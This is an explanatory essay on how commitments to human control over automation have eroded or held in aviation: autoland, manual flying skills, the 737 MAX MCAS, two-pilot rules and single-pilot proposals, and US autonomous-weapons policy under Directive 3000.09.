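# How promises of human control over automated systems weaken as the systems are deployed

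## Aircraft autopilots: automatic landing, lost practice and the 737 MAX

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to keep it on a chosen heading, height or route without the pilot's hands on the controls. On an airliner it works alongside an autothrottle, which sets engine power, a flight director, which shows the pilot what control inputs to make, and a flight management computer, which holds the whole route. Aviation rules have long committed airlines to keeping pilots in control, and the wording of this commitment has hardly changed for decades. It says that the pilots watch what the equipment does and can disconnect it and fly the aircraft themselves. They are "on the loop", meaning that they are free to intervene but are not asked to approve each action. This commitment has held much better for some functions than for others. The pilot's role shrank most openly in automatic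 landing, which is also where the change had the most evidence behind it.

### Automatic landing

In the 1940s and 1950s, winter fog thickened by coal smoke could close London's Heathrow airport for days at a time. The British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) at the end of the Second World War to find a way of landing in it. In *Automatic Blind Landing*, Taylor (1945) explained that the unit put automatic landing ahead of further work on approach aids because he expected the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams that mark the path down to a runway, to ease bad-weather flying considerably within a few years. Charnley (2010), then the unit's superintendent, described the resulting system in *Blind Landing*, a 1959 paper that its publisher later put online. The system followed the ILS beams for the approach, then switched to a magnetic cable on the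 ground and a radio altimeter, which measures height, when it needed more accurate information. After extensive flight tests in all weathers, Charnley concluded that it landed more precisely than a human pilot.

The difficulty lies in the last few hundred feet. On a normal three-degree approach, an aircraft is about 6,000 feet from touchdown at a height of 300 feet, and about 2,000 feet from touchdown at 100 feet. A small course correction that takes ten seconds at 180 knots covers about 3,000 feet, so the crew can make it from 300 feet but not from 100. The lower the system is to take the aircraft, the smaller the error it can leave for the crew to correct.

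British European Airways had asked for an airliner that could land in zero visibility, and its Trident jets brought the BLEU work into passenger service. Engineers automated the landing in stages. On early flights, once the crew could see the runway, the second officer switched off only the autopilot's roll control and steered by hand while the autopilot raised the nose for touchdown (the flare). If anything looked wrong, the second officer disconnected the rest. Automatic control of engine power came next, and as the ILS beams became more accurate, crews left the roll control engaged for longer, eventually until the aircraft was on the ground. The FAST Museum in Farnborough dates the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight to 10 June 1965 and the first truly blind one to 4 November 1966. British authorities did not clear the Trident to use the system routinely in thick fog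 until 1972, when they approved it for the first grade of the lowest-visibility category. They approved it for the next grade in 1975.

Britain's Air Registration Board required that automatic landing cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, about a tenth of the rate for human pilots at the time. Engineers could not fly ten million test landings, so they measured how landings scattered around the intended touchdown point, estimated how often each component would fail, and combined the failure rates in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to an accident. Later rules also limited the scatter. Advisory Circular 120-28D, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 1999, allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance that an aircraft would touch down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway, and the same chance that its outer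 wheels would land more than 70 feet from the centreline.

A single autopilot could not reach the target. Suppose that one autopilot channel fails once in 10,000 landings. If it is the only channel, and a failure close to the ground is fatal, the system misses the target by a factor of a thousand. The Trident had three channels, and a voting mechanism disconnected any channel that disagreed with the other two, so that the landing could continue. Danger then required two failures in the same landing, which happens about three times in 100 million if the failures are independent. The Vickers VC10 and later Concorde reached a similar result with two self-checking pairs. Engineers call such a system fail-operational. A cheaper, fail-passive system disconnects without disturbing the aircraft's flight and leaves the pilot to take over or climb away. The calculation depends heavily on the failures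 being independent, because voting cannot detect a fault that all three channels share, such as a distorted radio beam.

Regulators made permission to land depend on visibility and on a decision height, the height at which the crew must abandon the approach unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights to continue. The table lists the categories as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, defined them in the 2010s. Runway visual range is the distance at which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway markings or lights.

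| Category | Decision height | Minimum runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or more | 550 m |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 300 m |
| IIIA | below 100 feet, or none | 175 m |
| IIIB | below 50 feet, or none | 50 m |
| IIIC | none | none |

In Categories I and II, a pilot must look outside and decide whether to land before the aircraft may continue below the decision height. Category III operations that have no decision height do not require this decision. The crew monitors the equipment and can break off the landing, but with a fail-operational system it does not have to do so after a single fault near the ground.

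An airline needed more than an aircraft's certificate to use these limits. Under EU-OPS, the European Union's airline rules of 2008, an airline introducing a new aircraft type had to record at least 30 approaches and landings with the system for a decision height of 50 feet or more, and at least 100 for a lower one. If more than 5% of them failed, it had to extend the trial in steps of ten until the failure rate came down. An airline new to low-visibility flying had to spend six months at Category II or IIIA before it could apply for IIIB. These requirements are evidence gates, meaning preset tests or records of performance that a system must pass before it gets more autonomy. They applied separately to the aircraft, the airport and the crew.

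The gates cover only the conditions the evidence came from. In fog, air traffic controllers keep other aircraft well away from the ILS transmitters, because a large metal body can bend the beam. In November 2011 the crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 made an automatic landing at Munich in weather that did not call for that protection. A departing aircraft disturbed the beam, and the 777 ran off the side of the runway. Nobody was hurt. The crew had the duty and the means to intervene, but the aircraft was only seconds from touchdown when it began to drift.

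Automatic landing therefore did reduce the pilot's role. Pilots were originally expected to see the runway before landing, but by the 1970s regulators had dropped that condition for approved aircraft, airports and crews. They did so in published rules, after flight tests and years of supervised use, and they required the system to meet a target set in advance. The Trident had been landing itself with passengers aboard for seven years before it received permission to do so in Category IIIA fog. There was commercial pressure, since fog cost British European Airways a great deal of money, but there is little sign that anyone relaxed the rule because uneventful landings had made them comfortable.

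### Taking over after long practice at watching

The pilots' duty to take over has never had gates of this kind away from the runway. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular without the force of law, says that each pilot must be "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft". It treats the pilot at the controls as controlling the aircraft whether the automatic systems are on or off. It also cites operational data showing that pilots fly by hand for only a small part of total flight time, usually at takeoff and landing. The wording of the commitment has not weakened, but pilots have lost most of the practice that used to keep them able to honour it. Crews now supervise machines that seldom fail, and people tend to monitor such machines badly because they expect them to work, a problem that researchers call automation complacency.

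To see which skills suffer in automated cockpits, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, through about five hours of tests in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (the climb away after an abandoned landing) by hand, both with the flight director and with basic instruments only. For comparison, they also flew the arrival, but not the other two phases, with the automatic systems on. The researchers also took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, and they secretly disabled the warnings that normally alert a crew to a failed instrument.

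The pilots' manual flying skills held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both autopilot and flight director off, yet on arrivals and approaches the researchers found no significant link between the level of automation, or recent practice, and how well pilots kept to their assigned course, speed and height. The missed approach was harder, and in one of the two hand-flown conditions pilots strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds. Their ability to think ahead was much weaker. None of the pilots practised beacon navigation in service, and only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three went below the minimum permitted height, and six failed to fly the published heading after the missed approach. The errors came from losing the habit of checking the chart, working out where they were and preparing the next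 step, rather than from forgetting procedures, since the pilots could still tune the beacons.

The instrument failures produced the most worrying results. When the altimeter responded slowly, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When Casner and colleagues blocked the airspeed system, 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power, and half set off the warning at least four times before they solved the problem. Those who reported practising such failures in recurrent training did no better than the rest.

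Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds were on something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time in basic hand flying. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that mental skills deteriorate in pilots who do not follow along while the machine flies. That may well be right, but the study cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that less attentive people both daydream more and cope worse. Sixteen volunteers are also too few to establish how common the weakness is among airline pilots.

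Five years before that study appeared, the crew of Air France Flight 447 had faced the airspeed failure in flight. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when it fell from its cruising altitude of 35,000 feet into the sea in about four and a half minutes, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew, according to AeroSafety World's (2012) account of the final report by France's accident investigators, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA). According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings disagreed. The autopilot then disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode in which the aircraft no longer prevents the pilot from stalling it. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots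 were at the controls.

The airspeed readings were lost for less than a minute, and an A330 will keep flying through such a loss if the pilot holds pitch and power steady. One copilot instead pulled the nose up, making what investigators called "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. Neither copilot recognised the stall, although the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning must later have been baffling, because it stopped at very low speeds, when the computers rejected the sensor data, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Investigators found that the copilots had never trained in manual handling at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height.

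AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France already recognised the probes' weakness, and that modifications had begun two days before the crash. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reviewed earlier icing events, accepted that the failure was severe and decided against making replacement mandatory. Regulators were relying on pilots to handle the fault, but pilots had little chance to practise for it because airspace rules generally require an autopilot at cruising height so that aircraft can fly only 1,000 feet apart.

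In the United States the response has mostly been advice. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page alert to airlines, reported that a recent analysis of flight data had found an increase in handling errors, and encouraged hand flying when workload was low and outside that tightly spaced airspace. By 2017 the FAA had added manoeuvres to compulsory airline training, including hand-flown flight without reliable airspeed and recovery from a stall. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) went further than the 2013 alert by recommending that, on ordinary flights, crews fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, but it advised airlines against monthly quotas unless they had scientific evidence for them. The 2022 circular repeats most of this and adds that pilots know many of the required hand-flown exercises so well that the exercises may not measure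 their underlying skill.

EASA is more cautious than the FAA about pilots practising with passengers aboard. In its June 2025 bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, EASA responds to the FAA's suggestion of extensive hand flying by asking airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it. It notes that airline policies in Europe range from using full automation except during takeoff and landing to switching it off whenever possible. The bulletin is not binding, and EASA judged that the problem did not justify a safety directive.

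Recent evidence from airlines suggests that much of this advice is not put into practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of about two dozen airlines that the training specialist Sunjoo Advani presented in late 2025. Three in ten respondents said they knew little about how well their own pilots fly by hand. Some comments described airlines that discourage or forbid practice on passenger flights, and pilots who avoid it because flight data monitoring, the routine computer analysis of recorded flights, will flag untidy flying. EASA recommends the same monitoring as the way to keep hand flying safe, so a tool meant to manage the risk of practice may also be reducing how much pilots practise. The sample is small, and the respondents were training managers and chief pilots describing their own airlines. Advani's separate data from one operator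 outside Europe are more direct evidence. They show that 25 to 30% of pilots made significant rudder inputs after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, where such inputs are normally unnecessary. In private flying, too, a US safety committee has warned that reliance on autopilots and fading hand-flying skills can contribute to crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

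This pattern is nearly the reverse of what happened with automatic landing. Nobody announced that pilots would lose the ability to take over, and no rule permitted it. Airlines had good reason to prefer automation, which both regulators credit with making flying safer, but the evidence for this concerned automation that was working. Before moving crews to near-constant autopilot use, airlines did not have to show that the crews could still diagnose a failed instrument at 35,000 feet. People tend to check a system less after many uneventful repetitions, and this habituation probably explains why pilots' minds wandered in the simulator. Company policy and airspace rules explain much of the lost practice, and individual pilots could not have changed those by being more vigilant.

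### MCAS: automation inside manual flight

The Boeing 737 MAX disaster began with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic flight control function that most of the aircraft's pilots did not know about. MCAS was not an autopilot. It operated only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up, so it could act against a pilot who had taken over and was flying by hand.

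Boeing had fitted the 737 with larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher. At steep nose-up angles, the engine casings produced lift, which made the controls feel lighter as the aircraft neared a stall. Certification rules require controls that become harder to pull as a stall approaches. MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that sets the aircraft's balance in pitch, to push the nose down.

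Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp high-speed turns. It acted only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and acceleration forces were high, and it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, flight tests showed that the MAX also needed help at low speed, where acceleration forces are modest and the tail has to move further for the same effect. Boeing dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Seattle Times, which reported both figures in March 2019, put the stabilizer's full nose-down travel at just under 5 degrees, so one activation could now use about half of it. A full activation took a little over nine seconds. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up with the thumb switches, MCAS reset and could activate again five seconds later, for as long as the measured angle stayed steep. MCAS relied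 on a single sensor for that measurement, according to preliminary findings by congressional investigators reported in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

Aviation engineers classify each failure by its consequences, and worse failures must be rarer: about one in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure, one in 10 million for a "hazardous" one and one in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise the movement as a runaway stabilizer, a fault that 737 pilots train for, and counter it within about four seconds. When Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, its engineers reasoned that high speed remained the more dangerous case, because the same tail movement has less force at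 low speed, and they did not redo the full analysis. That reasoning was defensible for one activation but did not account for repeated ones. The safety assessment that the FAA received still contained the old limit of 0.6 degrees.

Boeing's simulator tests also reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that might cause it. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in September 2019 that a faulty sensor would set off a stall warning and conflicting speed and height alerts at the same time. Boeing had some indication that four seconds was an optimistic response time. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* summarised the congressional finding on this point, which was that the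 company changed neither the design nor the training.

Pilots could not compensate for any of this, because the flight manual did not explain MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to leave it out, and the FAA group that sets training requirements agreed without knowing how much Boeing had expanded the system. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. Boeing had a commercial reason for the request, since it wanted airlines to be able to move their crews from the older 737 without simulator sessions. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such sessions.

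On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 out of Jakarta, and the system repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it with nose-up trim more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots of the runaway-stabilizer procedure, at first without naming MCAS. That December, an internal FAA risk assessment estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer around 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 followed part of the procedure and cut the electric power to the stabilizer, but at their speed the hand wheel for moving it was too stiff to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

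In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the 737 MAX crashes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five factors the committee blamed: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, concealment, conflicts of interest among those who certified the aircraft, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) adds that the committee found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

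The FAA allowed the MAX back into service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground, on the condition that MCAS had new limits. The software now compares two sensors and stays inactive if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each steep-angle event, and the pilot can always overcome its movement of the stabilizer by pulling on the control column. Pilots have to train for it in a simulator.

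The danger of relying on a single sensor, as the MAX function did, was already known, since British engineers had refused half a century earlier to let one faulty channel control a landing. Those engineers went back to the evidence each time they extended the Trident's autonomy, whereas the MAX function's authority over the tail grew fourfold under an approval granted for less. Habituation also explains much less here than it does for hand flying. The aircraft had been in service for only 17 months when the Lion Air jet crashed, and its pilots could hardly have grown used to a function that nobody had told them about. If habit played any part, it was at Boeing and the FAA, where decades of experience with older 737s had made it seem safe to assume that a crew would spot a runaway stabilizer in time. Commercial pressure explains the rest, because a fresh analysis or a page in the manual might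 have led the regulator to require the simulator training that Boeing had sold the MAX as not needing.

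## The two-pilot rule in airline cockpits

Human control of an airliner also depends on how many people are in the cockpit. Until the 1980s, many US jets carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and other systems from a separate panel behind them. Airlines and manufacturers eliminated the flight engineer's position despite resistance from the main pilots' union. The requirement for two pilots has held since then, although aircraft makers now want to let one pilot fly alone for part of a long flight. Supporters of the smaller crew in 1981 had years of flight records to draw on, while supporters of single-pilot flying today have nothing comparable.

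### How the flight engineer left the cockpit

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traced the argument over airline crew size to 1931, when US regulations required a copilot only on the larger aircraft and most airliners flew with a single pilot. Two pilots became usual from 1933. In 1948, after a series of accidents to four-engine aircraft, the Civil Aeronautics Board required a flight engineer on any airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. Pilots and engineers had asked for the extra person because traffic was getting heavier and aircraft more complex. Most manufacturers and the airlines' trade association had opposed it.

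Weight is a crude measure of a crew's workload, and in 1965 the FAA dropped its weight limit for new designs and asked manufacturers to show that their proposed crew could handle the work. It approved the Douglas DC-9 for two people that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, still wanted three in the 737. In 1970 federal arbitrators made United Airlines keep a third person in its 737s for the length of the pilots' next contract, and three other airlines followed. When one of them, Wien, cut its crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike, and a presidential board settled the dispute in the airline's favour in 1979. United flew its 737s with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, and Eastern Air Lines agreed under union pressure to have a third seat in the new 757.

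The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a later version of the DC-9 that the FAA approved for a crew of two in August 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, after a deal with ALPA that averted a walkout. Its members were McLucas, who had run the FAA, Drinkwater, who headed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Leaf, an air force general. They had 120 days to complete their work.

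ALPA argued that a third crew member could watch for other aircraft, deal with distractions and step in if a pilot collapsed. It also said that the new cockpits would replace physical work with mental work, which nobody was measuring properly. The manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had taken over most of the flight engineer's job, and that a person with little to do gets bored and distracts the pilots. They said a lone pilot who could reach every control might cope better than two pilots, one of whom had to leave their seat to work a sick engineer's panel.

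To test these claims, McLucas and colleagues compiled a list of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. They counted 74 as crew-related, meaning investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
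| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The only statistically significant difference between two- and three-person crews was in total accidents per departure, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. The rate of crew-related accidents per flight hour was lower for three-person crews, but based on the figures, flights with two-person crews were about half as long on average. Most accidents happen near airports, so an hour of short flights carries more risk than an hour of long ones, regardless of crew size.

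Some of the other evidence supported ALPA. In a voluntary reporting system run by NASA, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported a near collision that they had seen coming, the third person had spotted the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody verified them and its staff often had to infer the crew size. It was also sceptical of the other side's figures and rejected Boeing's claim that two-person crews had the better record. It found 84 cases since 1962 in which a crew member had become incapacitated in flight on a US airline, none of which had led to a fatal accident.

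The task force reported in July 1981 that two-person crews were "at least as safe" as three-person crews, and that safety did not justify a third person in the DC-9-80, the Boeing 757 and 767 or the Airbus A310. The first claim slightly overstates the evidence, since failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. ALPA had proposed testing each new aircraft in a simulator with both crew sizes. The task force refused because it doubted that any practical experiment could isolate the effect of crew size, so a small benefit from the third person could have gone unnoticed. But two-person jets had by then made more than 19 million departures in over 14 years, and a large loss of safety would probably have been visible.

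Pilots' opinions were a poor guide to safety because they depended on what the pilots were used to. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots used to three-person crews doubted that two people were as safe, while those used to two saw no difference. This made the accident record more important. ALPA later wrote in *Aviation's Safeguard* that the two-person crew had been "rigorously tested and proven to be safe" before the union changed its policy. The endorsement carries some weight because it comes from a former opponent, but it also suits the union, which is now defending the second pilot.

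### The present rule and the case for relaxing it

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires US airlines to fly with at least two pilots, one in command and the other second in command, and the wording was the same in February 2026. Smaller commercial operators must carry a second pilot in any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. US rules for approving a new aircraft design also require the manufacturer to consider what happens if one of the two pilots becomes incapacitated. The European Union requires two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet, and in any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

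However, neither pilot has to stay awake for the whole flight. European guidance allows "controlled rest", in which one pilot sleeps for up to 45 minutes during a quiet part of the flight and then takes 20 minutes to recover before flying again. On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting.

Manufacturers approached EASA with a plan to extend this practice. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone in cruise for about two to two and a half hours at a time while the other slept, so long flights would need fewer pilots. "Single-pilot operations", with one pilot for the entire flight, might follow later.

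Leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise would extend an existing practice, since one pilot already flies alone during controlled rest or when the other goes to the toilet. Cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight, and the manufacturers would allow the arrangement only with the autopilot on and no serious fault or bad weather expected. The researchers who later assessed the idea for EASA assumed that suitable aircraft would avoid collisions and begin an emergency descent automatically. A longer sleep might also leave pilots fresher for landing. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, argues that the aim is to stretch the limits on how long a crew may fly, though the plan could have both aims.

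### EASA's study of reduced crews

EASA commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to lead a study with the Italian firm Deep Blue, the German Aerospace Centre and other partners. The study's main question was whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compared the two arrangements across 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire. It drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

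A lone pilot's incapacitation proved hard to detect. A fellow pilot can notice closing eyes, sweating or a strange decision, and can ask a question. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly impaired. Rutten and colleagues concluded that a machine should do about as well, but found no single instrument that detects every form of impairment. Software that looks for odd control inputs helps little in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long periods. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might arrive too late, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

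Fatigue makes the problem worse. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In a larger survey for the European Cockpit Association, 76% of 7,200 pilots said they had had a "microsleep" on duty in the previous month, according to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026). That figure may be too high for pilots in general, because the union commissioned the poll and, as EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026) notes, taking part was voluntary. The survey can be used to argue both for and against the manufacturers' plan, which might give tired pilots more sleep but would leave nobody in the next seat to notice if a pilot flying alone nodded off.

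The resting pilot cannot take over at once, either. People who have just woken suffer from sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and poor judgement that can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen has roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeper would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. In less extreme emergencies, the pilots in the experiments found it unrealistic for the woken pilot to stay out of decisions for a fixed recovery period, especially if that pilot was the captain.

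Workload was manageable when nothing went wrong but could become high during a complicated failure, although crews varied a great deal. The lone pilot also had nobody to check their decisions. One pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose to divert to an unsuitable airport and corrected the mistake only when the other pilot returned. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because the planned single-pilot period lasted up to 150 minutes and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

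A few results favoured the manufacturers. In one experiment, crews that had just ended a single-pilot period handled an engine fire as well as other crews did and showed no measurable effect of sleep inertia. But the experiment was small, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not quantify any loss of safety from flying with one pilot. They could not judge how well several systems meant to replace the second pilot would work, because the manufacturers had given them no details. They also expected little financial benefit because they assumed limits on flying time would stay the same, although the purpose of the plan is to fly long routes with fewer pilots.

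EASA accepted the conclusion in 2025 and shifted its rulemaking to better cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. It has not permanently ruled out smaller crews. It might reconsider them if a future "Smart Cockpit" can monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, but only after the technology has proved effective with two pilots aboard. This condition is close to an evidence gate, although EASA has not specified how well the technology must perform.

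Pressure to change the two-pilot rule has continued. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) expected Airbus to continue its research. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, while developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. In response, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) widened a campaign started by ALPA and the international pilots' federation, bringing in cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers in December 2026. According to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, some airlines back the manufacturers' proposals.

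### Safety evidence or bargaining power

Pilots have an interest in keeping two jobs in every cockpit, and they can defend it by striking, since an airline cannot easily replace them. AFM.aero attributed EASA's pause partly to opposition from unions such as ALPA. Similar opposition once kept a flight engineer in United's 737s as a third crew member for more than a decade after the FAA had approved the aircraft for a crew of two.

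The flight engineer's removal also shows the limits of the pilots' bargaining power. In 1981 ALPA had just obtained a presidential inquiry by threatening a walkout, but it still lost when the accident record showed no benefit from a third crew member. If bargaining power alone were enough, the flight engineer would probably have lasted much longer. Manufacturers today have no comparable record for single-pilot flights, because the law prevents airlines from flying large passenger jets with one pilot. They must rely on simulators and on systems that outsiders have not been able to examine.

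The unions' own safety figures don't show how much a second pilot adds either. In a white paper posted by Cleared to Dream, ALPA estimates that when pilots intervene in a malfunction, 99.9994% of cases end without an accident. It credits this to crews of at least two, but doesn't compare them with pilots flying alone. The specific hazards in the EASA study are much better evidence, particularly that incapacitation is detected slowly and that a lone pilot has no one to catch a mistake.

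Safety evidence therefore explains the 2025 decision better than union pressure does, but the outcome also depended on which side had the burden of proof. The 1981 task force asked whether safety justified adding a third person to an aircraft that the FAA had already approved for two. EASA asked whether flying with one pilot could be as safe as flying with two, and those who wanted the change had to show that it could. Unions have helped keep the burden on that side by turning any proposal to remove a pilot into a public dispute. This is easier than protecting manual flying skills, because people would notice if an airline removed a pilot from the cockpit.

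## United States policy on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

Since 2012, the US rule on autonomous weapons has required designers to leave room for human judgment about the use of force, but it has not required a person to approve each attack. Many people, including at least one Pentagon official, have described the rule as stricter than it is. It is also much harder to check than the two-pilot rule, which anyone can check by counting the people in a cockpit. In June 2026, President Trump gave the Defense Department 90 days to update the rule, as part of a drive to adopt military AI faster.

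### Armed drones and the first directive

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US officials defended armed drones by stressing that people controlled them. A pilot and a sensor operator flew each Predator or Reaper from a ground station, and the aircraft could not fire until a person decided it should. The Air Force came to prefer the name "remotely piloted aircraft", partly to emphasize this human control.

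The Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan*, published in 2009 and looking ahead to 2047, predicted that people would move from being "in the loop", where the aircraft could not act without their approval, to being "on the loop", where they would monitor decisions that the aircraft carried out. The Air Force expected computers to become much faster than people at making combat decisions. The plan also said that political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions of letting a machine decide to kill.

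Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Its stated aim, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The department revised the directive in January 2023 to account for advances in AI. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

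### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "a human operator", but the 2023 version defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" seems to change nothing.

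| Category | Who selects the target | Operator's role after activation | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | May be none once a homing missile is in flight | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can stop an attack | Required, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | None needed | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

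The distinction between the first category and the others is narrow. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as one particular flotilla, and leave the weapon to track the boats, rank them and decide when to fire. If the operator instead sends the weapon to sink any boat of a certain model in a stretch of sea, the weapon counts as autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a type of target. Some missiles that find their target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous, if crews follow procedures that make it likely the missile will detect only the targets the operator chose.

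The directive's central requirement is that all these weapons be designed to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before the weapon is switched on, by deciding where to send it, for how long and against what. The weapon must then finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The option to get more input is the closest the directive comes to making an autonomous weapon wait for a person, and it applies only when the weapon would otherwise exceed those limits.

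The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. In a 2018 paper, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. There is a good military argument for this flexibility. A warship facing a volley of missiles may have seconds to respond, and it could be sunk if a sailor had to approve each shot. A slow search for targets in a town calls for a very different level of human judgment. But the flexibility also leaves outsiders with no fixed limit for judging whether a commander has gone too far by letting a weapon search for targets over a wider area or for a longer time than before.

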